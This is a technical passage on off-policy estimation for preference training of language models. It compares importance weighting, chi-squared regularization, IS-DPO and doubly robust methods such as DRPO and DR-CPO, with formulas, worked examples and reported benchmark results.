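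Other methods weight each token by its own ratio, as implementations of PPO usually do. This ignores how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce the text before that token. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) argues that this approximation is inaccurate and makes training unstable when the data come from a very different policy. The paper proposes multiplying the ratios of all tokens up to the current one instead. If every token has a ratio of 1.05, this prefix ratio is 2.7 at token 20, 130 at token 100 and 17,000 at token 200. It leaves out the later tokens, so the reward still reflects how the old policy would have continued. Because the product still grows, a related method mentioned in *EPIC* sets different clipping bounds at different positions.

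These corrections are mainly used in reinforcement learning when the text was sampled from an older version of the model being trained. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares such methods, and every ratio in its comparison uses probabilities logged by the sampler. In a preference dataset from other models, the responses don't come from a version of the model being trained, and their sampling probabilities aren't logged.

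### Dividing by the total weight

Self-normalization divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of responses. For preference pairs, the two identities for winners and losers suggest

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i,y_{w,i})}{\sum_i\big[w(x_i,y_{w,i})+w(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]}.$$

This estimate always lies between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary IPS can put the chance of winning above 1. If all the propensities are wrong by the same factor, that factor cancels out.

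The self-normalized estimate is biased because it is a ratio of two random sums, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. In the three-response table with 1,000 answers, self-normalization reduces the standard deviation from 0.104 to about 0.035 with a bias of less than 0.001, so it does much better there than the cap.

The bias is large when a few responses have most of the total weight. With a single response, the normalized weight is always 1, so there is no correction. Self-normalization also can't make up for missing overlap. If the log in the example contained no C, the new policy's true value would still be 0.83, but ordinary IPS would give 0.11 on average, because C makes up 80% of the new policy's responses and would contribute nothing to the estimate. The self-normalized estimate would be 0.55, the new policy's average over A and B.

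*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines both remedies by clipping the log-ratios of whole responses and then normalizing the weights over the correct answers in a group sampled for the same prompt. If the group contains no correct answer, the weights are undefined and the method uses a different term. According to the paper, the exact result it proves for fresh samples no longer holds with clipping and normalization over a finite group.

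### Penalizing variance, and how a policy can profit from avoiding the log

Choosing the policy with the highest IPS estimate tends to select an overrated one, just as optimizing against a reward model does. With IPS, the most overrated policies are usually far from the logging policy, where the estimates are least reliable.

Swaminathan and Joachims therefore add a penalty for variance. Writing $\hat R^M(\pi)$ for the clipped IPS estimate of a policy's loss and $\hat V(\pi)$ for the sample variance of the weighted losses, they minimize

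$$\hat R^M(\pi)+\lambda\sqrt{\hat V(\pi)/n}.$$

The penalty comes from a bound on the true loss that holds with high probability for all policies in the family at once. This approach is called counterfactual risk minimization. The penalty deliberately biases the choice towards policies that the log can evaluate well, so a better policy may lose to a worse one because the log contains less evidence about the better one.

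The method works only if the losses lie in a suitable range. If every loss is zero or positive, a policy that gives zero probability to every logged action gets a perfect score, an estimated loss of zero with no variance. Adding a constant to all losses can therefore change which policy is chosen, which doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning. Swaminathan and Joachims shift and rescale the losses to lie between −1 and 0, so that actions outside the log count as the worst possible. Even then, too large a value of $\lambda$ again favors policies that avoid the logged actions.

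The two identities for preference pairs suggest either maximizing half the average weight of the winners or minimizing half the average weight of the losers. Both give unbiased estimates for any fixed policy with overlap, but the second can fail as a training objective. A language model can minimize it completely by writing text that appears nowhere in the log, which is easy because a log contains almost none of the possible responses. The first objective gives such a policy zero, the worst possible score.

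Maximizing the winners' weights has the opposite weakness, because a flexible policy can concentrate probability on the logged winners whether they are good or bad, as the overparameterized networks did in the bandit experiments. Researchers call this propensity overfitting. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) notes that self-normalization was a response to it.

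Faury and colleagues also prove that the variance penalty equals the worst loss over all reweightings of the logged data within a small chi-squared distance of the original. Replacing the chi-squared distance with a KL divergence gave better policies on their four benchmark datasets. Both distances measure how far the reweighted data is from the original data, not how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

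London and Sandler penalize the distance between the learned policy and the logging policy. Their bound on the loss contains a KL divergence between the learned distribution over decision rules and an initial one, which they set to the logging policy. In practice they penalize the squared distance between the two policies' parameters. This was competitive with the variance penalty and simpler to compute, which suggests that the KL penalty in preference training might also control variance with little computation.

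### What a KL penalty misses

The variance of the importance weights equals the chi-squared divergence between the two policies:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1=\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi(y\mid x)-\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence cannot exceed this quantity but can be far smaller. Suppose the logging policy gives a response a probability of one in a million and the new policy gives it 1%, with all other probabilities reduced in proportion. The KL divergence is 0.08, and the variance of the weights is 100. With $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty for this change is 0.008 points of reward, although the log would contain the response only about once in 500,000 pairs.

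Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is therefore too weak to prevent overoptimization. Their analysis assumes that the reference policy generated the pairs. The central step also applies to the direct method. If $\Delta$ is the error of a reward model, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi|\Delta|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w|\Delta|\big]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\Delta^2]}.$$

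So the spread of the weights drives the variance of IPS and also limits how much worse a reward model can be on the new policy's responses than on the logged ones. In the three-response table, the limit is 0.241 and the absolute bias of the direct method is 0.240.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The best policy under both penalties satisfies $r(x,y)=\beta\,(w+\log w)$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $w$ here is the probability ratio to the reference policy. The DPO derivation then gives a similar loss, with $w+\log w$ in place of $\log w$. They call this method chi-squared preference optimization ($\chi$PO), and they clip the difference between the two responses' terms because $w$ can be very large. The KL penalty is still needed because the chi-squared penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero, which makes the derivation fail.

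If rewards range from 0 to $R$, optimizing under the KL penalty can make a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as before. With the added penalty, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

An example by Huang and colleagues shows why this matters. With 100 logged pairs, it has one prompt and the following four responses.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Wrong candidate reward |
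|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare, good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The learner must choose between the two reward functions, one of which is true. About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the log, so both functions fit equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the bad response a probability of 60%, and the average true reward is 0.20, compared with 0.255 for the reference policy. Reward-model training with the same mistaken reward would end at the same policy. $\chi$PO gives the bad response a probability of 3% and the common one 93%, for an average true reward of 0.47. Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 increases DPO's average to about 0.42, but Huang and colleagues prove that in larger versions of the problem, with rarer responses, DPO does much worse than $\chi$PO at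 any $\beta$.

Huang and colleagues prove that $\chi$PO comes close to any policy that the log covers well, even if the log covers other policies badly. Its shortfall in reward is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the mean squared weight of the policy to match. For DPO, the bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent. The guarantee for $\chi$PO assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the network can express the best policy under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) obtains guarantees in a similar setting without extra caution in the estimates, but under a stricter coverage condition.

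The test of $\chi$PO used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, and a one-billion-parameter model. The figures are win rates against a baseline, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

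$\chi$PO is much less sensitive than DPO to a small $\beta$ or long training. At the usual settings in the first row, the difference between them is within experimental error. $\chi$PO also applies a stronger total penalty at the same $\beta$, so the lower rows partly compare strong regularization with weak.

### Replies to the chi-squared argument

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) argues that the KL penalty already bounds the probability ratio between the reference policy and any policy that could be optimal under the penalty. One can therefore optimize the estimated reward directly, without an allowance for uncertainty. The number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall.

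However, the bound on the ratio is exponential. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) observes that the guarantee includes a factor exponential in the reward range divided by $\beta$, and constructs a single-decision problem with observed rewards in which the direct approach fails because the data cover only the best policy. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), lowering the estimate where data are sparse makes the dependence polynomial, and the data then need to cover only one good policy.

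The two sides also measure success differently. Huang and colleagues count only the reward, while the reply subtracts the KL penalty from it, which makes cautious policies look better. The reply is persuasive when $\beta$ is large, because the exponential factor is then modest. But at $\beta=0.1$ and a reward range of 1, the factor could already be in the thousands, so the argument for a stronger penalty still holds.

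### Importance weights in the DPO loss

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the weights into the DPO loss itself. The method, IS-DAAs, also works with similar losses such as IPO, and its DPO version is called IS-DPO.

They start from how DPO restrains the policy. Let $\rho$ be the winner's log-ratio to the reference policy minus the loser's. For small $\rho$, the DPO loss of a pair is approximately

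$$\log 2-\tfrac12\beta\rho+\tfrac18\beta^2\rho^2.$$

The linear term favours the preferred response, and the squared term limits how far the policy moves. If the pairs come from the current policy, the squared term's gradient points in the same direction as the KL penalty's. With logged pairs, the squared term loses this effect as the policy moves away from the one that generated them, so probability can shift to unrated responses, as in the example from Azar and colleagues.

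IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' ratios. This weight has the reference policy in the denominators, but is otherwise the same as the one Ackermann and colleagues use to refit reward models.

If the reference policy generated the pairs and overlap holds, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the DPO loss on new pairs from the current policy. To control the variance, Nguyen and colleagues clip the product at a constant $\epsilon$. They describe this as an upper limit, though their formula uses a maximum where an upper limit requires a minimum. Of the limits they tested, $\log\epsilon=1$ worked best, which caps each pair's weight at about 2.7.

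A pair's weight can still be close to zero. If each response has 200 tokens and the policy has made every token 0.95 times as likely, the product of the ratios across the pair is about $10^{-9}$. If the ratio is 1.05 for the winner's tokens and 0.95 for the loser's, the product is about 0.6. So in practice, the clipped weights mostly remove the influence of pairs that the policy has made less likely. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio falls during training, and they compare the effect to early stopping.

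Their experiments used Llama-3.2-3B after supervised fine-tuning. On TL;DR, a gold reward model was used to label the preferences and score the results. With $\beta=0.01$, DPO and most of its regularized variants reached their best win rate after 30–40% of the data and then declined. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level, and it had the highest average win rate at each strength of regularization. With the chosen limit, its best win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries was about 92%.

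For dialogue, they trained for one pass with $\beta=0.05$ on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) data and on UltraFeedback. The HH columns below show win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show results for the models trained on UltraFeedback, with AlpacaEval 2.0 as a win rate and MT-Bench as a score out of 10.

| Method | HH, reward model (%) | HH, GPT-4 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | MT-Bench |
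|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
| $\chi$PO | 81.3 | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 84.6 | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beat DPO on all four measures, by about three points on HH. The standard deviation between runs was below one point, but the GPT-4 comparison used only 256 prompts, which alone gives the win rate a standard error of about 2.7 points. Gains of this size over DPO can be hard to confirm. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 DPO variants on school mathematics problems. One variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 points over five runs, but the lead was not statistically significant after correction for the number of variants.

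IS-DPO also probably did not work the way its theory describes, by correcting the distribution. The denominator of its weights comes from the reference policy, a fine-tuned Llama model, but other models wrote the responses in HH and UltraFeedback, so the ratios are not true importance weights on those datasets. On TL;DR with weak regularization, the square root of the KL divergence settled at about 5.5, a divergence of about 30. The mean squared weight of a single response would then be at least $e^{30}$, or about $10^{13}$, and no dataset would be large enough for an accurate correction. The true divergence may be lower, because the formula Nguyen and colleagues print for estimating it has one ratio upside down, but even a divergence of 10 would leave little usable information.

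If gradients pass through the weight, a policy can also reduce a weighted loss of this kind by making both logged responses less likely, because the DPO loss is always positive. Nguyen and colleagues keep the weight outside the gradient in their theorem, but they do not specify this in their printed loss.

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a 2024 method, addresses this problem by normalizing its weights by length, so they don't grow or vanish exponentially with the number of tokens. Because of this normalization, the weights only approximate training on the policy's own responses. According to *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), WPO gives more influence to pairs that are likely under the current policy and treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients, so that the model can't lower the loss by changing the weight.

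## What do doubly robust hybrids gain?

Reweighting whole responses creates a lot of variance, and a reward model has a bias that more sampling cannot remove. A doubly robust estimator uses the weights only to correct the model's errors, which are usually smaller than the outcomes. Xu and colleagues apply this idea to preference pairs in doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), and Lin and colleagues apply it to single texts with numerical ratings.

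### A correction for each preference pair

DRPO begins with an estimate of $p(\pi)$, the new policy's chance of beating the logging policy. It needs a preference model $\hat g(x,y,y')$, which predicts the probability that $y$ beats $y'$, and the importance weights $w=\pi/\pi_0$. If the preference model's predictions for the two orders of a pair add up to one, the estimator is

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x_i,y,y_i^{(a)})\big]+\tfrac12\big(w(x_i,y_{w,i})-w(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)\big(1-\hat g(x_i,y_{w,i},y_{l,i})\big)\Big].$$

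The inner sum is the direct-method estimate from before. The rest is a correction based on the human's actual choice. Its last factor is the model's error on the logged pair, which is 0.1 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance and 0.7 if it gave the winner 30%.

The difference in weights converts this error into an error about the new policy. Suppose the new policy produces the winner more often than the logging policy did, and the loser less often. If the preference model scored the winner too low, it probably scored the new policy too low as well, so the correction raises the estimate.

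Both weights appear because the estimator uses each pair in both orders, once as the winner's result against the loser and once the other way around. If the two logged responses are identical, the label is random, but the weights cancel, so it doesn't affect the correction.

The earlier example with a formal and a casual answer shows how the correction works. People prefer the formal answer 73% of the time, the logging policy wrote it 90% of the time, and the new policy chooses each answer half the time. The new policy's true chance of winning is 0.408. Suppose that a wrong preference model puts the chance that people prefer the formal answer at 60%, and that a wrong estimate of the logging policy puts the share of formal answers it wrote at 80%. The table shows the average result of each estimator.

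| Models | Direct method | IPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.460 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Wrong logging policy | 0.408 | 0.367 | 0.408 |
| Both wrong | 0.460 | 0.367 | 0.438 |

To see why one correct model is enough, write $\Delta=\hat g-g$ for the preference model's error and $\delta$ for the relative error in the propensity, as in the bandit analysis. The direct method is wrong by the average of $\Delta$. With correct weights, the correction subtracts exactly that average. With wrong weights it subtracts the average of $(1-\delta)\Delta$ instead, which leaves

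$$\text{bias}_{\mathrm{DR}}=\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_0}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\Delta(x,y,y')\big].$$

This is the product of errors from the bandit estimator, with an error about preferences in place of an error about rewards.

Using both orders also reduces the variance. In the example, with correct models and 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is 0.024 if the estimator uses each pair in one order and 0.013 if it uses both. IPS has a standard deviation of 0.016. If the preference model gives every contest a 50% chance, the doubly robust estimator still has a standard deviation of 0.015. The estimate is then $\tfrac12$ plus a quarter of the average difference between the winners' and losers' weights, which is the average of two pure weighting estimates, one from the winners and one from the losers.

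Xu and colleagues prove that no regular estimator can have a smaller mean squared error in large samples than the doubly robust one, provided that the product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$. At 10,000 pairs, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so errors of a little under 0.1 each would be about small enough. With the direct method alone, the preference model's own error would have to be below about 0.01.

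### From the estimate to a training method

DRPO trains the policy to maximize $\hat p_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the estimated logging policy. The estimated logging policy therefore both supplies the propensities and acts as the reference policy in the KL penalty. The preference model can be a reward model passed through the Bradley-Terry formula, or a more general model that allows cyclic preferences. Both the preference model and the estimated logging policy stay fixed during training.

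At each step, the algorithm takes logged pairs of responses and samples new responses to the same prompts from the current policy, three per prompt for summaries and two for dialogue. The preference model predicts each new response's chance of beating the logged ones, and the algorithm updates the policy to make each new response more likely in proportion to that chance. Training a policy with a reward model is similar, but uses rewards instead of win probabilities.

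The correction adds an update based on the logged pair itself, in the direction

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\hat g(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big[\bar w_w\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\bar w_l\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar w_w$ and $\bar w_l$ are the clipped weights of the winner and loser. This has nearly the form of a DPO update, which also raises the winner and lowers the loser in proportion to a prediction error. In DPO the prediction comes from the policy's own implicit reward, so the update shrinks as the policy learns the pair. In DRPO it comes from the fixed preference model, and the update shrinks only if the weights do.

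Xu and colleagues clip each weight to between 0.04 and 2.5. This range is narrow for whole responses, though they call it wide. The weight of a 50-token summary reaches the upper limit when the policy has made each token about 1.9% more likely, and the lower limit when it has made each about 6% less likely. After that, the clipped correction mostly adds DPO-like updates, so DRPO in practice is roughly a blend of reward-model training and DPO.

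Clipping also breaks exact double robustness. In the example with two answers, the casual answer has a weight of 5. With the wrong preference model and the correct logging policy, capping the weights at 2.5 gives an estimate of 0.437 instead of 0.408, so the correction removes less than half of the direct method's bias.

The algorithm treats the clipped weight as a constant and multiplies it by the gradient of the response's log-probability. A response therefore keeps some influence even when its weight leaves the permitted range, whereas ordinary clipping would give it no gradient.

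The other detail concerns the KL penalty, for which the algorithm averages

$$\frac{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}-1-\log\frac{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

over samples from the current policy. The average value equals the intended divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. But the algorithm differentiates this expression with the samples held fixed, and the resulting gradient is on average that of the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. The opposite divergence is a weaker guard against rare, overrated responses. In the earlier example of a response that rises from one in a million to 1%, the opposite divergence is only 0.01, compared with 0.08 for the intended one. The theory for DRPO assumes the intended one.

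### Bounds on the loss from wrong models

Assuming the Bradley-Terry model holds, Xu and colleagues compare how much true reward DRPO and the two standard methods each lose relative to the best policy. Let $e_r$ be the root mean squared error of the reward model and $e_\pi$ the relative error of the estimated logging policy. As in the earlier bound for DPO, $v$ measures the complexity of the set of policies and $c$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best and second-best response. Up to constant factors and smaller terms, the bounds on the lost reward are as follows.

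| Training | Upper bound on the lost reward |
|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_r$ |
| DPO | $e^{-c/\beta}+\frac1\beta\sqrt{v/n}+e_\pi$ |
| DRPO | $\beta+\sqrt{v/n}+e_r\,e_\pi$ |

If both errors are 0.1, the last term is 0.1 for PPO and DPO and 0.01 for DRPO. When the Bradley-Terry model is false, a similar bound for DRPO still holds on the loss in the chance of winning, with the error of a general preference model in place of $e_r$.

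The bounds assume that rewards are bounded and that the set of policies has limited complexity and contains the best policy. They also assume that no policy in the set makes a response more than $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely as either the logging policy or its estimate does. Finally, the reward model and the estimated logging policy must come from data other than the $n$ pairs.

The DPO bound needs more assumptions. The true reward must be the implicit reward of some available policy, the best response must beat the second-best by a fixed margin, and the logging policy and its estimate must both give every response a probability of at least $\varepsilon$. A language model can write so many different responses that any $\varepsilon$ meeting the last condition would be too small to be useful.

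Constant factors also make DRPO's advantage smaller than it appears in the table. In the proofs, PPO's error term is $e_r/\sqrt\varepsilon$ and DRPO's is $e_r e_\pi/\varepsilon$. If importance weights can reach 100, these are $10\,e_r$ and $100\,e_r e_\pi$, so DRPO's term is smaller only when $e_\pi$ is below 0.1. The sampling term $\sqrt{v/n}$ also has a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$ for DRPO, but not for PPO. As expected from the bandit theory, DRPO removes some bias but adds variance that depends on overlap.

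All three are upper limits, so a smaller limit does not prove that DRPO loses less reward. Xu and colleagues argue that PPO does depend on the reward error in some settings, such as when the reward is linear and the prompts follow a normal distribution.

### A test with a known answer

Testing the estimator requires a policy whose chance of winning is known, so Xu and colleagues built one using IMDb film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 25,000 reviews and had it complete reviews from their first five words. A sentiment classifier replaced the human labeler and scored how positive each completion was. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these scores into random choices between pairs of completions, then trained the policy on those choices with DPO. Over 25,000 test prompts, the policy's completions beat those of the original model with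 an average probability of 0.681.

The estimator was then used to recover this value from logged pairs. The correct preference model was the classifier itself, and the wrong one returned random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct logging policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was GPT-Neo before fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the error was by far the largest when both models were wrong, and it hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. The error was much smaller when either model was right. When both were right, the mean squared error was close to zero at 1,500 pairs.

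They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a model more than 50 times larger. The table gives root mean squared errors, computed from the mean squared errors they report.

| Models | 500 pairs | 1,000 pairs | 2,000 pairs | 3,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.158 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Wrong logging policy | 0.259 | 0.146 | 0.116 | 0.092 |
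| Both wrong | 0.515 | 0.263 | 0.208 | 0.214 |

In the row for the wrong preference model, the error should in theory fall towards zero because the logging policy is correct, but it stalls at about 0.13. A likely cause is that this test clipped the weights at 100, which still seems to leave some bias even though the cap is much looser than the one in training.

With the wrong logging policy, the error keeps falling but starts high. The preference model in that row is perfect, so the direct method alone would have had no bias, and the wrong weights only added noise. The experiment reports no results for the direct method or IPS alone, so it shows that the doubly robust estimator tolerates one wrong model, but not how much it improves on the simpler estimators. It also pairs a perfect model with a useless one, whereas real preference models and estimated logging policies are somewhere in between.

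### Summaries and dialogue

For training, Xu and colleagues used two standard tasks and had GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, choose the better of two responses. On the TL;DR summaries, they trained models with one billion parameters. They estimated the logging policy with a public model trained on a different dataset, so the estimate was probably inaccurate. DRPO clearly beat both PPO and DPO with both Bradley-Terry and general preference models, and also at lower sampling temperatures. At low temperatures, when the model picks its most likely words more often, DPO did better and PPO did worse.

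The talk slides *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, compare DRPO with seven other methods on the same task.

| Opponent | DRPO's win rate on TL;DR (%) |
|---|---|
| ORPO | 57.5 |
| cDPO | 63.5 |
| rDPO | 65.0 |
| RSO | 69.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 72.5 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 90.0 |
| IPO | 98.5 |

The competing methods differ in purpose. Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO are variants of DPO that allow for wrongly labelled pairs, and ORPO uses no reference policy. DPO and its variants ran mostly with a software library's default settings, while PPO used the best of three KL penalties. IPO's loss rate of 98.5% suggests that it failed under its settings, so this result provides little evidence about double robustness. The narrow win over ORPO may also be uncertain. All the rates are multiples of half a percentage point, which is consistent with 200 comparisons each. With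 that many comparisons, DRPO's lead over ORPO would be only about two standard errors.

The results were closer on the HH dialogues, with models of 1.5 billion parameters. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched DPO. DRPO with the general preference model did best.

PPO was difficult to train on this task. Reward models trained for longer were overconfident, and the policy learned to repeat high-scoring words. Xu and colleagues therefore used a reward model from an early stage of training, which ranked 72.1% of test pairs correctly. DRPO used the same reward model, so its win over PPO suggests that it is less sensitive to reward errors. The correction may not be the only reason, because DRPO also maximizes the predicted chance of winning instead of the predicted reward, which by itself limits the effect of an overrated response.

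A further test ran the HH models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. Models are usually compared with GPT-4 Turbo, but all of these nearly always lost to it, so this test compared them with the model before preference training. The two columns show win rates with and without an adjustment for response length.

| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
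| Dr. DPO | 92.2 | 90.9 |
| rDPO | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| DRPO | 86.4 | 84.8 |
| cDPO | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| DPO | 83.9 | 84.1 |
| RSO | 80.6 | 79.5 |
| IPO | 78.3 | 78.9 |
| ORPO | 75.9 | 53.9 |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 73.6 | 71.3 |

DRPO came third, only slightly ahead of plain DPO. The best method, Dr. DPO, has no separate preference model or propensity correction, though DRPO had beaten it 72.5% of the time on TL;DR. Xu and colleagues regard DRPO and the methods for noisy labels as complementary because they address different problems.

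### Texts with numerical ratings

Lin and colleagues call their propensity-weighted method causal preference optimization (CPO). It is unrelated to contrastive preference optimization, which has the same abbreviation. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model $\hat r$ that predicts a text's rating. Its estimate of a policy's value is

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_0(y_i)}\big(r_i-\hat r(y_i)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\pi(\tilde y_j)}{\pi_f(\tilde y_j)}\,\hat r(\tilde y_j).$$

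The first sum corrects the rating model's errors on $n$ rated texts. The second is the direct method, computed from $m$ unrated texts $\tilde y_j$ that a fixed language model $\pi_f$ generated in advance. Because these texts do not come from the new policy, the direct method needs importance weights here too. DRPO avoids these weights by sampling new responses at every step, which takes more computation.

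The extra weights add variance, so the hybrid is not always better than CPO. With $w=\pi/\pi_0$, $\tilde w=\pi/\pi_f$ and $\bar r$ for the true average rating of a text, the reduction in variance satisfies

$$n\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}})-\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)\big)=\mathrm{Var}(w\bar r)-\mathrm{Var}\big(w(\bar r-\hat r)\big)-\frac nm\mathrm{Var}(\tilde w\hat r).$$

The hybrid therefore helps if the rating model predicts reasonably well and $m$ is large enough. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the first two terms are 9.71 and 1.09. If the fixed model is the logging policy, the last variance is 4.29. The hybrid then has less variance than IPS once $m$ exceeds about half of $n$, which means about 500 sampled texts for 1,000 rated ones. Sampling texts takes less effort than collecting ratings, so this condition is usually easy to meet when the weights are moderate.

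The doubly robust estimate is unbiased if either the rating model or the propensities are correct. Lin and colleagues argue that the propensities are always correct for their data because an experiment assigned texts to readers at random. If each reader gets one of 1,000 texts with equal probability, each propensity is 1/1,000.

However, the known propensities are zero for every text outside the collection, and a language model nearly always writes such texts, so using them directly would violate overlap. The experiments instead use probabilities from the language model Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the texts in the experiment. Lin and colleagues justify this as a way to reduce variance. It also gives new texts a positive probability, but because these propensities are estimates, the guarantee from random assignment no longer applies exactly.

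They trained Llama 2 7B on two datasets. One contains social media comments that readers marked as hateful or not, and the goal was to generate less hateful text. The other contains short arguments about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong. Readers rated from 0 to 100 how much the United States should support Hong Kong, and the goal was to generate text that leads to high ratings. The table shows the doubly robust estimate of each trained model's average reward.

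| Training | Hate speech | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the texts only | 0.219 | 24.5 |
| Rating model only | 0.244 | 22.3 |
| CPO | 0.230 | 26.0 |
| DR-CPO | 0.245 | 25.2 |

DR-CPO was trained on this same estimate, so the measure may favour it. GPT-4 also compared the models' texts for 2,000 prompts. On hate speech, DR-CPO beat fine-tuning and the rating model alone by statistically significant margins, and its win over CPO was just short of significant. On Hong Kong, CPO beat the same two baselines by statistically significant margins and also did better than DR-CPO.

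The quality of the rating model can explain the difference. A model can predict fairly easily whether a comment is hateful, but the Hong Kong ratings were so hard to predict that Lin and colleagues used a linear regression on word categories. Training on its predictions alone gave worse results than no preference training. According to the variance formula, a model that predicts this poorly can add more noise than it removes. Human judges also agreed only weakly about which Hong Kong texts were better, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's agreement with them was 0.22.

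A separate experiment tested protection against confounding, where something other than the text affects both what people read and how they rate it. Lin and colleagues imitated an extreme case by reversing the sign of every Hong Kong rating before fitting the rating model, but left the ratings in the correction term unchanged. For each method, GPT-4 compared 600 pairs of texts from models trained with and without the reversed ratings. Training on the rating model alone did significantly worse with the reversed ratings. CPO has no rating model, and two separate runs performed about equally.

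DR-CPO did better with the reversed ratings than with the correct ones. Double robustness explains why the reversal did no lasting harm, but not why it helped. If the rating model predicts exactly the negative of the true average, its error is twice the true average, so the corresponding part of the variance is four times that of plain IPS. Lin and colleagues don't explain the improvement, but the original rating model was poor, so the difference may have had little to do with its predictions.

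### Rankings of models

The problem is easier for doubly robust methods when the aim is to rank finished models. On leaderboards such as LM Arena, people compare the answers of two models without knowing which is which. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) proposes DMLRank, which combines scarce human judgments with predictions from another source, such as a language model acting as a judge. The judge serves as the reward model, and averaging its predictions alone would carry its bias into the ranking. To correct for this, DMLRank takes the differences between the human labels and the judge's predictions, and weights each one by the inverse of the probability that people were asked about that pair of models.

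These propensities do not depend on the length of the text. If a leaderboard with 20 models picks one of the 190 possible pairs at random for each prompt, a comparison that involves a given model has a weight of 10 in that model's average win rate, however long the answers are. The operator chooses the probabilities and so knows them exactly. Frauen and colleagues derive which pairs to label to get the narrowest confidence intervals on a fixed budget.

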